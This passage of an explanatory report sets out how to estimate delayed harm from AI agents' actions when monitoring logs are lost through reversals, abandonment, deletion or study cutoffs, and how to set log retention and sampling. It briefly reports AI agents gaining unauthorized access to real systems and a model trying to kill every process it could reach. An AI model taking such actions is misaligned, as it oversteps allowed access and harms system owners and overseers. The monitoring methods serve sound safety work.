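Data on users who gave up are scarcer. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that had run into trouble, such as errors or failed tests. Users who appeared to be novices at the task abandoned 19% of these sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Anthropic counted a session as abandoned only if it failed and produced no code. Such a session can carry little risk of delayed harm because it leaves no code to cause problems later, although the agent may still have deleted a file or changed a server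 setting.

The estimate can be too high or too low depending on why users leave. Suppose the invented fleet has no reversals, so 290 of the 10,000 actions cause harm by day 90, a true rate of 2.9%. On day 1, users abandon sessions containing 2,000 of the actions. The actions stay in place, but the company can no longer see their effects. If users left because the job was done, and all 2,000 actions have low scores, the 8,000 still in view cause 70 + 200 = 270 harms and the estimate is 3.4%. If users left because something looked wrong, and 500 of the 2,000 have high scores, the 8,000 still in view cause 75 + 100 = 175 harms and the estimate is 2.2%.

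Comparing two models is harder still, because different kinds of users may abandon each one. Oodally and colleagues simulated clinical trials and found that the new drug looked better than it was when patients with a poor outlook left the group taking it, or when patients with a good outlook left the comparison group.

In the lung cancer trial CodeBreaK 200, patients knew which drug they would get. Of those assigned to the older drug, 13% never took it, compared with 1.2% of those assigned to the new one. Most of the untreated patients in the older-drug group withdrew within five weeks, and the analysis censored them on day 1. Similarly, if users of a new AI model abandon bad sessions while users of the old one abandon easy sessions, both patterns will make the new model look safer than it is compared with the old one.

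A model developer may not even know that a session has ended. Anthropic says it has no reliable way to group requests into sessions when they come through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses to call the model. Only the customer could say whether the work had finished or the user had given up.

Abandonment can also prevent a log from being saved. The SWE-chat sessions come from a tool that stores each transcript with the code the user commits. If the user throws away everything the agent wrote, the transcript never reaches the dataset. Baumann and colleagues report a mean success score of 73.2 out of 100 for the recorded sessions. If missing sessions made up 10% of all sessions and all deserved a score of zero, the mean would be 65.9, and at 30% it would be 51.2. The missing sessions therefore make the agents look more successful, but their effect on a delayed-harm rate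 is unclear. Discarded code can't fail months later, but commands the agent ran before the user gave up may have had lasting effects.

### Deleted logs

If an action's log is deleted on day 30 and the action causes harm on day 50, the company may receive a customer complaint that it can't connect to the action.

Companies have good reason to keep suspicious logs longer than routine ones, because investigators are more likely to need them. In another variant of the invented fleet, nobody reverts anything. The monitor flags the 1,000 high-score actions. The company keeps the logs of those actions for the full 90 days and deletes the logs of the 9,000 unflagged actions on day 30.

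| Group (invented data) | Actions | Harms by day 30 | Unharmed after day 30 | Harms on days 31–90 | Logs after day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unflagged | 9,000 | 30 | 8,970 | 60 | Deleted |
| Flagged | 1,000 | 80 | 920 | 120 | Kept |
| All | 10,000 | 110 | 9,890 | 180 | |

The true rate is again 290 out of 10,000, or 2.9%. Up to day 30 the company sees everything, and the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share still unharmed is correct at 9,890 out of 10,000, or 0.989. After day 30 only flagged actions remain at risk, and 800 of the 920 get through to day 90 without harm. The pooled estimate of the delayed-harm rate is therefore

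$$1-0.989\times\frac{800}{920}=14.0\%.$$

This is almost five times the true rate. The method assigns the 8,970 unflagged actions the same risk over days 31 to 90 as the flagged ones, which is 120 out of 920, or 13%. It therefore estimates 1,170 harms among the unflagged actions, which actually caused 60.

The error is much larger than in the reversal examples because the company has lost data on nearly 90% of its actions. A low overall rate limits how far the estimate can rise when only a few safe actions disappear, but not when almost all of them do and the estimate for the last 60 days is based on the dangerous ones.

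Deleting logs, or moving them where analysts can't read them, can also bias the estimate downwards. Suppose the company keeps the unflagged logs and, on day 30, moves the flagged ones to a legal archive that its analysts can't open. The second factor is then 8,910 out of 8,970, and the estimated rate is 1.8%.

The deletion rule uses only the flag and the date, so the reasons for these losses are fully recorded. Computing separate curves for flagged and unflagged actions still doesn't solve the problem, because the company has no record of any unflagged action after day 30. It can report a 30-day rate of 1.1% for the whole fleet and a 90-day rate of 20% for flagged actions. To estimate a 90-day rate for the whole fleet, it would need outside information about the unflagged actions.

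### When the end of the study is informative

Analysts usually treat censoring at the end of a study as harmless. Oodally and colleagues explain that a patient who is still well when a trial closes is not expected to differ in future risk from patients with longer follow-up.

That is reasonable if the late arrivals resemble the early ones. Kaplan and Meier's laboratory example relied on the same condition, since it used 30 items from the 1955 batch to predict the second year of the 1956 batch. If the manufacturer had changed the design between batches, the prediction could have been badly wrong. Companies that run agents make such a change whenever they switch to a new model version. The newest version always has the shortest follow-up, so the later part of the curve comes entirely from older versions.

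To see the effect, keep the totals from the deletion example, with 110 harms by day 30 and 180 later, but assume that the company keeps all its logs. An old model version executed half of the 10,000 actions at least 90 days ago. A new version executed the other half exactly 30 days ago. The old version causes 35 harms by day 30 and 60 more by day 90, while the new one causes 75 and will cause another 120. After day 30, the Kaplan–Meier curve depends only on the 4,965 unharmed actions of the old version. The estimate is

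$$1-0.989\times\frac{4{,}905}{4{,}965}=2.3\%,$$

although the true rate for the mixture is 2.9% and the rate for the new version is 3.9%. If the two versions swapped places, so that the newer one was safer, the estimate would be 3.5%. Nobody has chosen which actions to stop following on the basis of risk in either case. The closing date is informative only because the version in use changed with the calendar.

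Separate curves for each version would show how they differ in the first 30 days, but not what happens to the new version between days 31 and 90. The company will probably want to know that before those days have passed.

The work that people give agents can change even if the model doesn't. Anthropic found that fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, while operating software, such as deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%. A faulty deployment may take longer to cause trouble than a failed bug fix, so recent sessions, which have had the least follow-up, could need longer follow-up than earlier ones.

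The users may change too. Anthropic reports that the number of people using Claude Code doubled between January and mid-February 2026. In Baumann and colleagues' SWE-chat data, the share of agents' code that survived into users' commits rose from 44.3% in the April 2026 release to 59.4% by September. But the number of repositories also more than tripled, and the share of sessions using Claude Code fell from 85% to 68.8%, so the figures don't show how much of the rise came from better models.

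Differences in follow-up time also make studies hard to compare. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reviews research on how long agents' code lasts before someone changes it. One study it covers followed code for at most three weeks and another for 90 days, while the paper's own study followed code for at least five months. The published studies disagree about whether agents' code lasts longer than human code. They also differ in what they count as a change and how they track it, so follow-up time may explain only part of the disagreement. Still, a new model with three weeks of data can't be reliably ranked against an old one with 90 days.

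### What to record for every lost case

Oodally and colleagues write that the first step in interpreting a trial is to collect enough data to understand why participants dropped out. For AI agents, the record of each case lost to follow-up needs four fields.

| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Cause | Reversal, abandonment, log deletion or end of study, followed by the specific reason, such as "looked dangerous", "duplicate" or "job finished" |
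| Time | The exact time at which follow-up ended, along with the time at which the action ran |
| Who decided | The user, the reviewer or the automated rule, including the version of the rule |
| Score at that moment | The suspicion score when follow-up ended, including the version of the monitor |

*SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents, offers categories for losses that begin with a user. It separates users who correct the agent, reject its work, interrupt it or redirect it. The "rejected" category is too broad for a study of delayed harm because it covers both refusing permission for an action and reverting one. A refused action never ran, so it doesn't belong in the data.

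Asking for the reason at the time is much better than reconstructing it later. When two people sorted 90 user messages from SWE-chat into corrections, rejections, reports of failure and ordinary messages, they agreed on 80. The language model that Baumann and colleagues chose to label the full dataset matched the agreed human labels only 67% of the time. The form should also allow "unknown", since a reviewer forced to choose a reason may pick the first one listed.

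If one decision removes many actions, they should share an identifier. Undoing a single deployment might revert 50 actions at once, and counting them as 50 independent judgements would make the data look more informative than they are. When Rahman and colleagues treated every line of code as independent, they found in 15 of 22 analyses that people changed Devin's code sooner than human code. They found this in only 3 of the 22 after allowing for the fact that lines in the same repository often change together.

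The score field must hold the score at the time of the loss because scores can change as evidence comes in. Suppose an action scores 0.1 when it runs. On day 12, a customer's complaint raises the score to 0.9, and a reviewer reverts the action. An analyst who has only the first score would conclude that staff had reverted a safe action. If the monitor keeps updating the score after the reversal, the latest score may be just as misleading, since it could reflect the reversal itself or things the reviewer could not have known on day 12.

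## Setting log retention before data are collected

In the deletion example, the estimate came out at 14.0% instead of 2.9%. No later analysis could supply the missing data, even if the analyst knew why the logs had disappeared. A company that wants a 90-day rate therefore has to choose its retention rules before the agents start work.

### Retention rules in 2026

Most companies that run agents buy access to a model from a provider, which keeps its own logs to look for abuse. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days by default. If its classifiers flag a chat as breaking the usage policy, it may keep the content for up to 2 years and the classifiers' scores for up to 7 years. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI needs them to protect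 its services or other people from harm.

Google's retention terms depend on how the customer reaches the model. For the Gemini API, Google's *Abuse monitoring* sets a period of 55 days for all prompts and outputs. On Google Cloud, Google may log prompts to most of its own models only if a classifier flags the activity as suspicious, and it keeps those prompts for up to 90 days. For other companies' models that it designates "Advanced AI", such as Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra, it logs everything and keeps the logs for up to 30 days.

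| Service | Routine content | Flagged content |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years |
| Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models | At least 30 days by default | Longer during a safety investigation |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Longer if needed to prevent harm |
| Gemini API | 55 days | 55 days |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | No abuse-monitoring log | Up to 90 days |
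| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" from other companies | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |

Many business customers want the provider to keep none of their data, which is called zero data retention. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required 30 days of retention for its most capable models, the Mythos class, even from customers who had zero retention for its other models. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, it did so because some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping that one gets through.

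Anthropic has since softened the rule. According to its *Covered Models*, eligible customers may for a limited time use the Fable models with zero retention in their own internal applications. Anthropic intends to move these customers to a system, announced in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, that stores the logs in cloud accounts the customers control. Metz reported in November 2026 that customers on the new system must still keep prompts and responses for 30 days (*Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*). OpenAI never imposed a general rule of this kind. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), it promised to keep offering zero retention for its best models, although it agrees that some serious risks show up only across several interactions.

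The EU AI Act will eventually set a longer minimum for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit. Providers and users of these systems will have to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, to the extent that they control those logs. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, the start date is now 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU product laws. An Annex III system that reaches the market before its start date is exempt unless somebody substantially modifies it afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Many coding agents will probably never count as high-risk, so a company can't rely on the Act for six months of data.

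The company can, however, keep its own logs. Google's *Data logging and sharing* describes logs of Gemini API calls that belong to the developer and are separate from those Google holds for abuse monitoring. The project owner can turn them on or off. A company's own logs are usually better for studying delayed harm. The provider sees the request to open a firewall port, but only the company is likely to find out on day 50 that an intruder has used the port.

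### Why flags make censoring depend on risk

A rule that deletes unflagged logs early selects actions by predicted risk, because the flag is a prediction of harm. In the deletion example, the estimate was 11 percentage points too high because the flagged actions still observed after day 30 were much riskier than the unflagged ones the company had lost (13.0% compared with 0.7%). If the flags did not predict harm, the two risks would be equal and the error would vanish. Improving the monitor makes the estimate worse. If the monitor still flagged 1,000 actions, 80 of which caused harm by day 30, but the flagged actions now accounted for all 180 later harms, the true rate would stay at 2.9% while the Kaplan–Meier estimate would rise from 14.0% to about 20%.

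A provider's flags may predict something other than delayed harm. Anthropic's 2-year retention period applies to logs that a classifier flags as violating its usage policy, such as a customer's request for help with fraud. An agent that deletes the wrong backup for an honest customer hasn't violated that policy, so its log will probably be deleted on the ordinary schedule. Anyone relying on the logs kept for 2 years would then learn a good deal about misuse but very little about accidents. It is hard to guess which way this would bias a rate that covers both.

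Zero retention can make the selection more extreme. For some zero-retention customers, OpenAI reserves the right to keep only the content that its classifiers flag, which it calls Safety Retention. All the content kept from those customers would then be flagged. Zero-retention customers also tend to be banks, hospitals and others with sensitive data, so a provider that computed a harm rate from its remaining logs would leave out agents that do some of the riskier work.

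Investigations cause a different problem, because they can make retention depend on the harm itself. Anthropic and OpenAI both allow longer retention to investigate a danger. Suppose that on day 28 customers complain about 20 unflagged actions, all of which cause harm after day 30. The company keeps these 20 logs for its investigators and deletes the other 8,950. An analyst who studies the unflagged group on its own then has only these 20 actions at risk after day 30. Because all 20 cause harm, the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the group's 90-day harm rate is 100%.

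The remedy is to end follow-up on the 20 actions at day 30, when the normal rule would have deleted their logs. Investigators can keep using the logs, but the analyst must ignore what happens to those actions after that day. Each extended log therefore needs a note of why it was extended and when it would otherwise have been deleted.

Users can delete logs too. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes a chat from its back-end systems within 30 days after a user deletes it. People may delete chats to tidy up or because something embarrassing happened, which is one reason to record who deleted each log.

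### How long harm takes to come to light

Some recent incidents took longer to surface than many of these logs are kept. An OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian Medicare portal on 18 June 2026, and the access came to light in August, 44 to 74 days later. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. These happened during tests and dated back to April, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026). The public therefore learned of the earliest one 91 to 120 days after it happened, though Anthropic may have found it sooner.

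The retention terms for customers' data may not have applied to the logs of these incidents, so we can't infer from them how long either company kept those logs. The dates are still a useful guide to how long logs might need to be kept. Thirty days would have been too short for the Medicare case, and 55 days might have been too. Ninety days would have been enough for that case, but slightly shorter than the gap between the earliest Anthropic incident and its disclosure. Six months would have covered both.

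These delays also come only from incidents that have been discovered. An incident from April that nobody has noticed yet will have a longer delay when someone finds it, so a list of known cases makes discovery look faster than it is.

A 90-day horizon therefore needs more than 90 days of logs if the company dates harm by when it occurred. Suppose an intruder uses a port on day 85 and an audit finds the intrusion 60 days later. The harm belongs in the 90-day rate, but the company can count it only if the log of the action still exists on day 145. If the company expects most harms to be discovered within 60 days, it should keep logs for 150 days and wait that long before reporting the rate. If it kept logs for only 90 days, it would miss harms discovered later and wrongly record those actions as harmless.

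### Four ways to set retention

For simplicity, the examples below again assume that the company discovers every harm on the day it occurs, so 90 days of logs are enough to estimate a 90-day rate.

| Retention rule | Estimated 90-day rate (invented data) | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged logs to day 90, others to day 30 | 14.0% | A badly wrong answer |
| Every log to day 90 | 2.9% | Long storage of 9,000 routine logs |
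| Every log to day 30 | None (the 30-day rate is 1.1%) | No data on later harm |
| Flagged logs and a random 10% of the others to day 90 | About 2.9% | A wide margin of error |
| A minimal record of every action to day 90 | 2.9% if the company can trace every harm | Untraced harms look like safe actions |

Keeping every log for the same period is the simplest solution. Flagged and unflagged actions then stay under observation equally long, and the analyst doesn't need to adjust for deletion. The main drawback is that most of the stored content is routine material that customers don't want kept. As Metz notes, Anthropic admitted in a risk report that its 30-day rule would be unpopular with customers who expected zero retention and could hurt its business. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation,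 which runs a well-known series of AI tests, also declined to run its verified tests on the model because it didn't want to expose its private questions.

Losing customers is a commercial problem, but it can also bias the estimated rate of harmful actions. If customers with the most sensitive work leave when the retention period gets longer, the company will have complete data on a less risky set of actions. The estimate will be right for the customers who stayed but may be too low for those the company wants to win back.

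Another option is to delete logs by date alone, so that nothing else about an action affects how long its log lasts. If the company deletes every log after 30 days, it gets a sound 30-day rate but learns nothing about the following 60 days. It could instead delete all its logs on the last day of each quarter. An action from the first day of the quarter would then have about 90 days of follow-up, and one from the middle about 45. The average log would last about 45 days, so this takes about half the storage of a 90-day rule.

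The Kaplan–Meier method can combine these unequal follow-up times, provided actions late in the quarter are as risky as actions early in it. That could easily be false for an agent that closes the accounts at the end of each quarter. The later part of the curve will also be imprecise, because only a ninth of the actions would have at least 80 days of follow-up. Staggering the deletion dates between randomly chosen groups of actions would address the end-of-quarter problem but would make the retention rule slightly more complicated.

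A company can also delete the content and keep a minimal record of each action. The record would hold an identifier, the time of execution, the suspicion score and a field linking the action to any later harm. Noting what the action touched, such as the number of a firewall rule, makes the link much easier to fill in. The record is small and contains no prompts or customer documents. If a complaint arrives on day 50, the company can look up the firewall rule, find the action and record the harm.

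This design can miss harms because investigators sometimes need the content to work out which action was responsible. Suppose the company keeps full logs for flagged actions and minimal records for the others, and can trace only 30 of the 60 later harms caused by unflagged actions. It would count 110 + 120 + 30 = 260 harms and report a rate of 2.6%. The other 30 harmful actions would appear in the data as fully observed and harmless, an error that is harder to spot than a missing log.

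Part of such a record can be kept after the content is deleted. Under its 2024 terms, Anthropic kept its classifiers' scores for 7 years for all products. The current terms mention the 7-year period only for flagged chats. A company that discards the scores of its unflagged actions can no longer tell, for example, how many of the lost cases scored just under the threshold and how many scored very low.

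### Keeping a random sample of unflagged logs

Keeping a random sample gives direct evidence about the deleted cases and takes much less storage than keeping everything. When an unflagged action runs, the company's software has a 10% chance of marking its log to be kept until day 90. The company deletes the other unflagged logs on day 30, as before. Nobody may add a log to the sample because it looks interesting, or remove one because a customer is important.

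In the deletion example, about 900 of the 9,000 unflagged actions enter the sample. About 3 of them cause harm by day 30, which leaves 897 at risk, and about 6 of those cause harm between days 31 and 90. For the first 30 days the company can use the logs of all 9,000 unflagged actions, and after that it uses the sample:

$$1-\frac{8{,}970}{9{,}000}\times\frac{891}{897}=1.0\%.$$

This is the correct 90-day rate for unflagged actions. Combining it with the 20% rate for flagged actions, as before, gives the true fleet-wide rate of 2.9%.

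The analyst has to estimate the two groups separately or count each sampled action ten times. Putting the 897 sampled actions and the 920 flagged ones into a single unweighted Kaplan–Meier curve would make flagged actions about half of those at risk after day 30, when they should be less than a tenth. The estimate would be 8.0%, better than 14.0% but still nearly three times the true rate.

The usual 95% interval for a count of six harms, based on the Poisson distribution for rare events, runs from 2.2 to 13.1. Multiplying by ten gives between 22 and 131 later harms among all the unflagged actions (the true number is 60). The company observed the other 230 harms directly, so the interval for the whole fleet's rate is 2.5% to 3.6%. This range is wide because the count is small, but it excludes 14.0%.

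#### How large the sample should be

Let $K$ be the number of later harms among all the unflagged actions and $f$ the share of unflagged logs that the company keeps. Each of the $K$ harms has a chance $f$ of being in the sample. Dividing the number of harms in the sample by $f$ gives an estimate of $K$, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{K(1-f)}{f}}.$$

A 95% margin of error is about 1.96 standard errors. If the company wants a margin of $M$ harms, it can rearrange the formula to find the share it needs:

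$$f=\frac{K}{K+(M/1.96)^2}.$$

For the invented fleet, $K$ is 60. With 10,000 actions, a margin of 30 harms is 0.3 percentage points on the overall rate.

| Margin on the fleet's rate (invented data) | Share of unflagged logs to keep | Logs kept after day 30 | Later harms expected in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.5 points | 8% | 760 | 5 |
| ±0.3 points | 20% | 1,830 | 12 |
| ±0.2 points | 37% | 3,280 | 22 |
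| ±0.1 points | 70% | 6,260 | 42 |

The margins in the top row are rough, because with so few harms the interval extends further above the estimate than below it. All the figures describe the harms that this fleet caused. Predicting the rate for the next 10,000 actions involves additional uncertainty, even with every log intact.

The company doesn't know $K$ in advance, so it has to guess from an earlier fleet or a pilot study. A high guess is safer, because if the true number is four times the guess, the margin will be twice as wide as planned.

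If none of $n$ sampled actions causes later harm, the later risk is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. For 897 actions this limit is 0.33%, or about 30 later harms among the 8,970. A company needs at least 3,000 sampled actions to show that the later risk is below 0.1%, and a sample of 3,000 would not be enough if even one of them caused harm.

Large companies can keep a much smaller share of their unflagged logs. If the fleet had a million actions with the same mix of risks, $K$ would be 6,000, and keeping 1% of the unflagged logs would give a margin of ±0.15 percentage points. The company would store about 9,000 logs after day 30, roughly as many as the small company would store if it kept everything.

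A company can also improve precision by keeping a larger share of logs at some scores than at others. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,000 unflagged actions have scores just under the threshold and account for 40 of the 60 later harms. Sampling theory suggests keeping logs at rates roughly proportional to the square root of the risk, or about 30% of these 1,000 and 7.5% of the other 8,000. This sample of 900 logs gives the same precision as a uniform sample of 1,350. The analyst must know each log's chance of being kept, because a log with a 30% chance represents about three actions and one with a 7.5% chance represents about thirteen.

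Some providers already have a similar arrangement. Under Private Retention, which applies to some customers who would otherwise have zero retention, OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of requests for automated safety review. This sample could be used to estimate delayed harm only if OpenAI selected the requests with known probabilities and kept them long enough for the harm to appear.

It is also useful to combine full logs for a random sample with minimal records for everything else. Investigators could use the full logs to trace the 6 later harms in the sample, then check how many the minimal records would have revealed. If those records would have revealed only three, the company should suspect that they are missing about half the later harms in the rest of the fleet, although a correction based on six cases would be very uncertain.

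### What privacy law allows

Keeping every log for years would be better for statistical analysis, but the law often forbids it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may keep data that identify people for no longer than its purposes require. The possibility of studying the data one day is unlikely to be a good enough purpose. The AI Act's six-month minimum also does not apply where other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

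The GDPR allows longer storage for scientific research and statistics if the company protects the people concerned with suitable safeguards. The company's lawyers would need to judge whether a private estimate of its own harm rate qualifies. The sizing calculation may help them, because it gives a specific reason for keeping 20% of the logs for 90 days and shows what the company would lose by keeping 8%. It also shows when a request is excessive. With a million actions, keeping every log in full would be hard to defend if 1% of them gave a margin of ±0.15 points.

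Minimal records raise fewer concerns than full logs, but the law still applies to them. Replacing a customer's name with a code leaves the record as personal data if the company can still connect the code to a person, and linking an action to later harm usually requires that connection. The company should therefore set a date for destroying the connection, such as day 150 in the example with a 60-day discovery delay. After that, it can keep totals that no longer identify anybody, such as the number of actions and harms in each score band. Similarly, Anthropic may keep anonymized data for longer than usual for research or statistics when a customer's contract permits it.

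Logs can also exist without being available to analysts. Google uses its logs of Advanced AI models only to monitor for abuse, so measuring a general rate of delayed harm might not be allowed. In the New York Times' copyright suit, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI stored the data separately under a legal hold, and only a small legal and security team could access it.

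The order also shows why customers worry about retention even when they trust the company. Courts can demand stored logs and attackers can steal them, as *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out. A 10% sample exposes far fewer routine conversations to these risks than full retention would, but customers in the sample are no safer than they would be under full retention. Encrypting the sample and giving access only to the people who link actions to harms would reduce their risk.

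Some data will be lost whatever the company decides. People in the EU can in many cases demand that a company erase their data, and a customer with a zero-retention contract may refuse to be sampled. If those customers' agents do riskier work, the sample will not represent the whole fleet. The company can still record anonymously how many actions it lost this way and what scores they had. It should report its rate as applying only to the remaining customers. If it plans to contact users who have left, it also needs a lawful basis for keeping their contact details.

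## Finding out what happened to reverted and abandoned cases

If a company doesn't know whether abandoned actions are more dangerous than the rest, it can contact some of the users who left and ask what happened. Reverted actions are harder to study because the harm they would have caused never occurred. The company has to estimate what would have happened, or find similar actions that were not reverted for reasons unrelated to risk.

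### Tracing a random sample of dropouts

Double sampling means following up a random subset of the people who dropped out of a study and letting each one represent several others. *Addressing an Idiosyncrasy in Estimating Survival Curves Using Double Sampling* (Frangakis and Rubin, 2001) shows how to use it to estimate survival curves. According to Johns Hopkins' *Software for Estimating Survival Curve with Double-Sampling Data*, the method needs no assumption about how the dropouts differ from everyone else. It does require that the traced dropouts be representative of all dropouts, and that people who joined the study at different times have similar prospects.

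In an extended version of the invented fleet, users abandon 900 of the 9,000 low-score actions on day 1, each in a separate session. These actions stay in place, but the company can no longer observe them. The other 8,100 cause 81 harms by day 90, so an analyst who treats the abandonments as independent censoring estimates a harm rate of 1%.

The company then picks 150 of the 900 at random, traces all of them and finds that 6 caused harm by day 90, or 4%. Each traced action stands for six abandoned ones, so the estimated rate for low-score actions is

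$$\frac{81+900\times\frac{6}{150}}{9{,}000}=\frac{81+36}{9{,}000}=1.3\%.$$

Across the whole fleet, the harm rate under current oversight rises from 1.3% to 1.6%, and the rate without reversal rises from 2.9% to 3.2% if $q$ is still 20%.

Because the calls found only six harms, the 95% interval for the risk among abandoned actions is wide, from 1.5% to 8.5%, which puts the low-score rate between 1.0% and 1.8%. Even so, the 150 phone calls are fairly good evidence that the abandoned actions were riskier than the others, which had a 1% risk.

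The correction can be much larger. *Estimated mortality on HIV treatment among active patients* (Holmes, Sikazwe and colleagues, 2018) covers 165,464 people on HIV treatment in Zambia. Clinics had lost touch with 28,111 of them, or 17%. Health workers tried to trace a random sample of 2,892 of these lost patients and found out whether 2,163 were alive or dead. About 17% of the lost patients had died, and including them raised the estimated two-year mortality from 1.9% to 7.0%. The clinics' records had missed most of the deaths because when patients died at home, the clinics saw only that they had stopped coming.

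### When traced users don't answer

Holmes and colleagues could not find out what had happened to a quarter of the patients they tried to trace, and their success rate ranged from 54% to 93% across sites. If the patients they couldn't find had died twice as often as those they found, about 21% of the lost patients would have died, instead of 17%.

The same thing could happen in the invented fleet if the company reaches only 120 of the 150 users and treats them as representative.

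| Who replies (invented data) | Harms found | Estimated risk among the 900 | Low-score rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 users | 6 | 4.0% | 1.3% |
| 120 users, including all 6 who suffered harm | 6 | 5.0% | 1.4% |
| 120 users, including 2 of the 6 who suffered harm | 2 | 1.7% | 1.1% |

Non-response is also informative censoring, on a smaller scale. We would expect the second row if angry users are keen to talk, and the third if they have closed their accounts and want no further contact with the company. In the third case, tracing has removed only a quarter of the original error.

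It's therefore better to try hard to reach everyone in a small sample than to send every user an email. If the company emailed all 900 users and 180 replied, it would have more data than from 150 phone calls, but it wouldn't know what the other 720 would have said. The Zambian health workers made at least three attempts to trace each patient. They searched paper records, phoned, and travelled into the community, by bicycle if necessary.

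They also worked through a list in random order, released in blocks of 25. A team that does this and runs out of money halfway has still traced a random sample, provided it finished the blocks it started. A clinic in Uganda instead chose whom to trace by administrative directive. According to *Comparison of Methods for Correction of Mortality Estimates for Loss to Follow-Up*, it traced recently lost patients at higher rates than earlier ones, which broke a central assumption of the correction method. A software company's support team would probably start with its biggest customers, which would break the same assumption.

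Cases don't all need the same chance of being sampled. *Deductive semiparametric estimation in Double-Sampling Designs with application to PEPFAR* (2019) argues that targeting some dropouts more than others can be more practical or informative. The analyst has to know each case's chance of selection and weight the case accordingly, as with the random sample of retained logs.

Agent logs help because they contain a lot of detail about the lost cases. Robins, Rotnitzky and Bonetti (2001), in *Discussion of the Frangakis and Rubin Article*, objected that the original method used "severely impoverished" data, with no record of when patients dropped out or how their symptoms had developed. A company usually knows the minute a user left and every suspicion score up to then. It can use these to choose which users to trace, or to check whether the users who replied had similar scores to those who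 didn't.

### Actions that started on different days

Every action in the invented fleet could be followed for 90 days. If some actions were too recent for that, combining the traced and untraced groups would be tricky. This difficulty is the "idiosyncrasy" in Frangakis and Rubin's title.

In a separate invented example, an AI executed 5,000 actions 90 days ago and another 5,000 actions 30 days ago. Each batch includes 500 dangerous actions. Their users leave on day 40 and the actions cause harm on day 60, so the true rate of harm is 10%. The company traces the 500 abandoned actions in the older batch and finds that all of them caused harm. None of the other 9,500 actions has caused harm so far. An analyst who estimates the rates for abandoned and other actions separately, then weights them by group size, gets 500 out of 10,000, or 5%.

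This estimate is wrong because it counts the 500 dangerous actions in the recent half among the 9,500 and treats them as safe. Their users haven't abandoned them only because the actions haven't reached day 40. The remedy is to put the traced actions back into a single Kaplan–Meier curve, weighted up if they are a sample. On day 60 this curve has 5,000 actions at risk and 500 harms, which gives the correct rate of 10% if older and newer actions are equally risky.

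### When and how to ask

The company operating an agent needs users' contact details before they leave. *Sampling-Based Approaches to Improve Estimation of Mortality among Patient Dropouts* describes Kenyan clinics where every patient provided locator information as part of routine care. The company could similarly ask users for a contact address and permission to follow up when they first sign in.

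Calling too early changes the outcome. If the company phones on day 20 and learns that the agent left a firewall port open, it has to tell the user, who will close it. Waiting until day 90 avoids this problem, but the company shouldn't wait if it already has a specific reason to think somebody is in danger. It can warn the user and record the warning as an intervention.

Users may also be unaware of the harm. Someone whose backup is missing will say all is well until they need it. Checking for the backup, with the user's permission, is more reliable than asking.

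### Replaying a reverted action

Tracing can't reveal $q$, the share of the 800 reverted actions that would have caused harm if they had stayed in place. One way to investigate $q$ is to restore a copy of the environment as it was before a reverted action, cut the copy off from the outside world, and let the action run.

OpenAI did something like this to test a monitor. After its long-running model had misbehaved in internal use, OpenAI replayed a small set of the environments where this had happened, with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It warned that the model might not pursue the same misaligned action each time, because of randomness and imperfections in the reconstructed environments.

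These replays concern detection, so they provide little evidence of how much harm the actions would have done. OpenAI also chose the environments because the model had misbehaved in them, so the replays can't be used to estimate a rate. To estimate $q$, a company should replay a random sample of its reverted actions. It should rerun the recorded commands instead of asking the agent to do the task again, because a fresh run may produce a different action.

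Replaying the same commands in a copy of the environment removes the agent's randomness, but the copy can still differ from the original. In one of OpenAI's low-severity cases, the model found that every shell command was hanging and issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill. The command timed out and never ran. In a clean copy with a working shell, it might have succeeded, so a replay could show damage that the original action didn't do.

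Replay is good at revealing mechanical consequences, such as whether a script deletes the only backup or a configuration change breaks the nightly job. It is much worse at revealing harms that depend on other people, including many delayed harms, because it runs in an isolated copy for safety. The copy has no intruders looking for open ports and no customer who needs the backup on day 50.

A partial solution is to use replay only for the first step and other data for the second. In the invented fleet, suppose 80 of the 200 high-score actions that stayed in place left something dangerous behind, such as an open port, and that these 80 accounted for all 40 harms. A dangerous condition therefore leads to harm half the time. If the company replays 100 of the 800 reverted actions and 60 leave such a condition, $q$ is about 60% × 50% = 30%, and the rate without reversal is 3.7% instead of 2.9%.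 This still assumes that an open port left by a reverted action would be as likely to attract an intruder as one that reviewers left alone, but that is more plausible than assuming the reverted actions were as dangerous as those that stayed in place.

### The parallel with self-driving cars

Developers of self-driving cars have faced this problem for years. During tests, a safety driver takes over when a collision seems possible, so nobody sees what the car would have done. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reports how Waymo estimated what would have happened in such cases over 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, Arizona.

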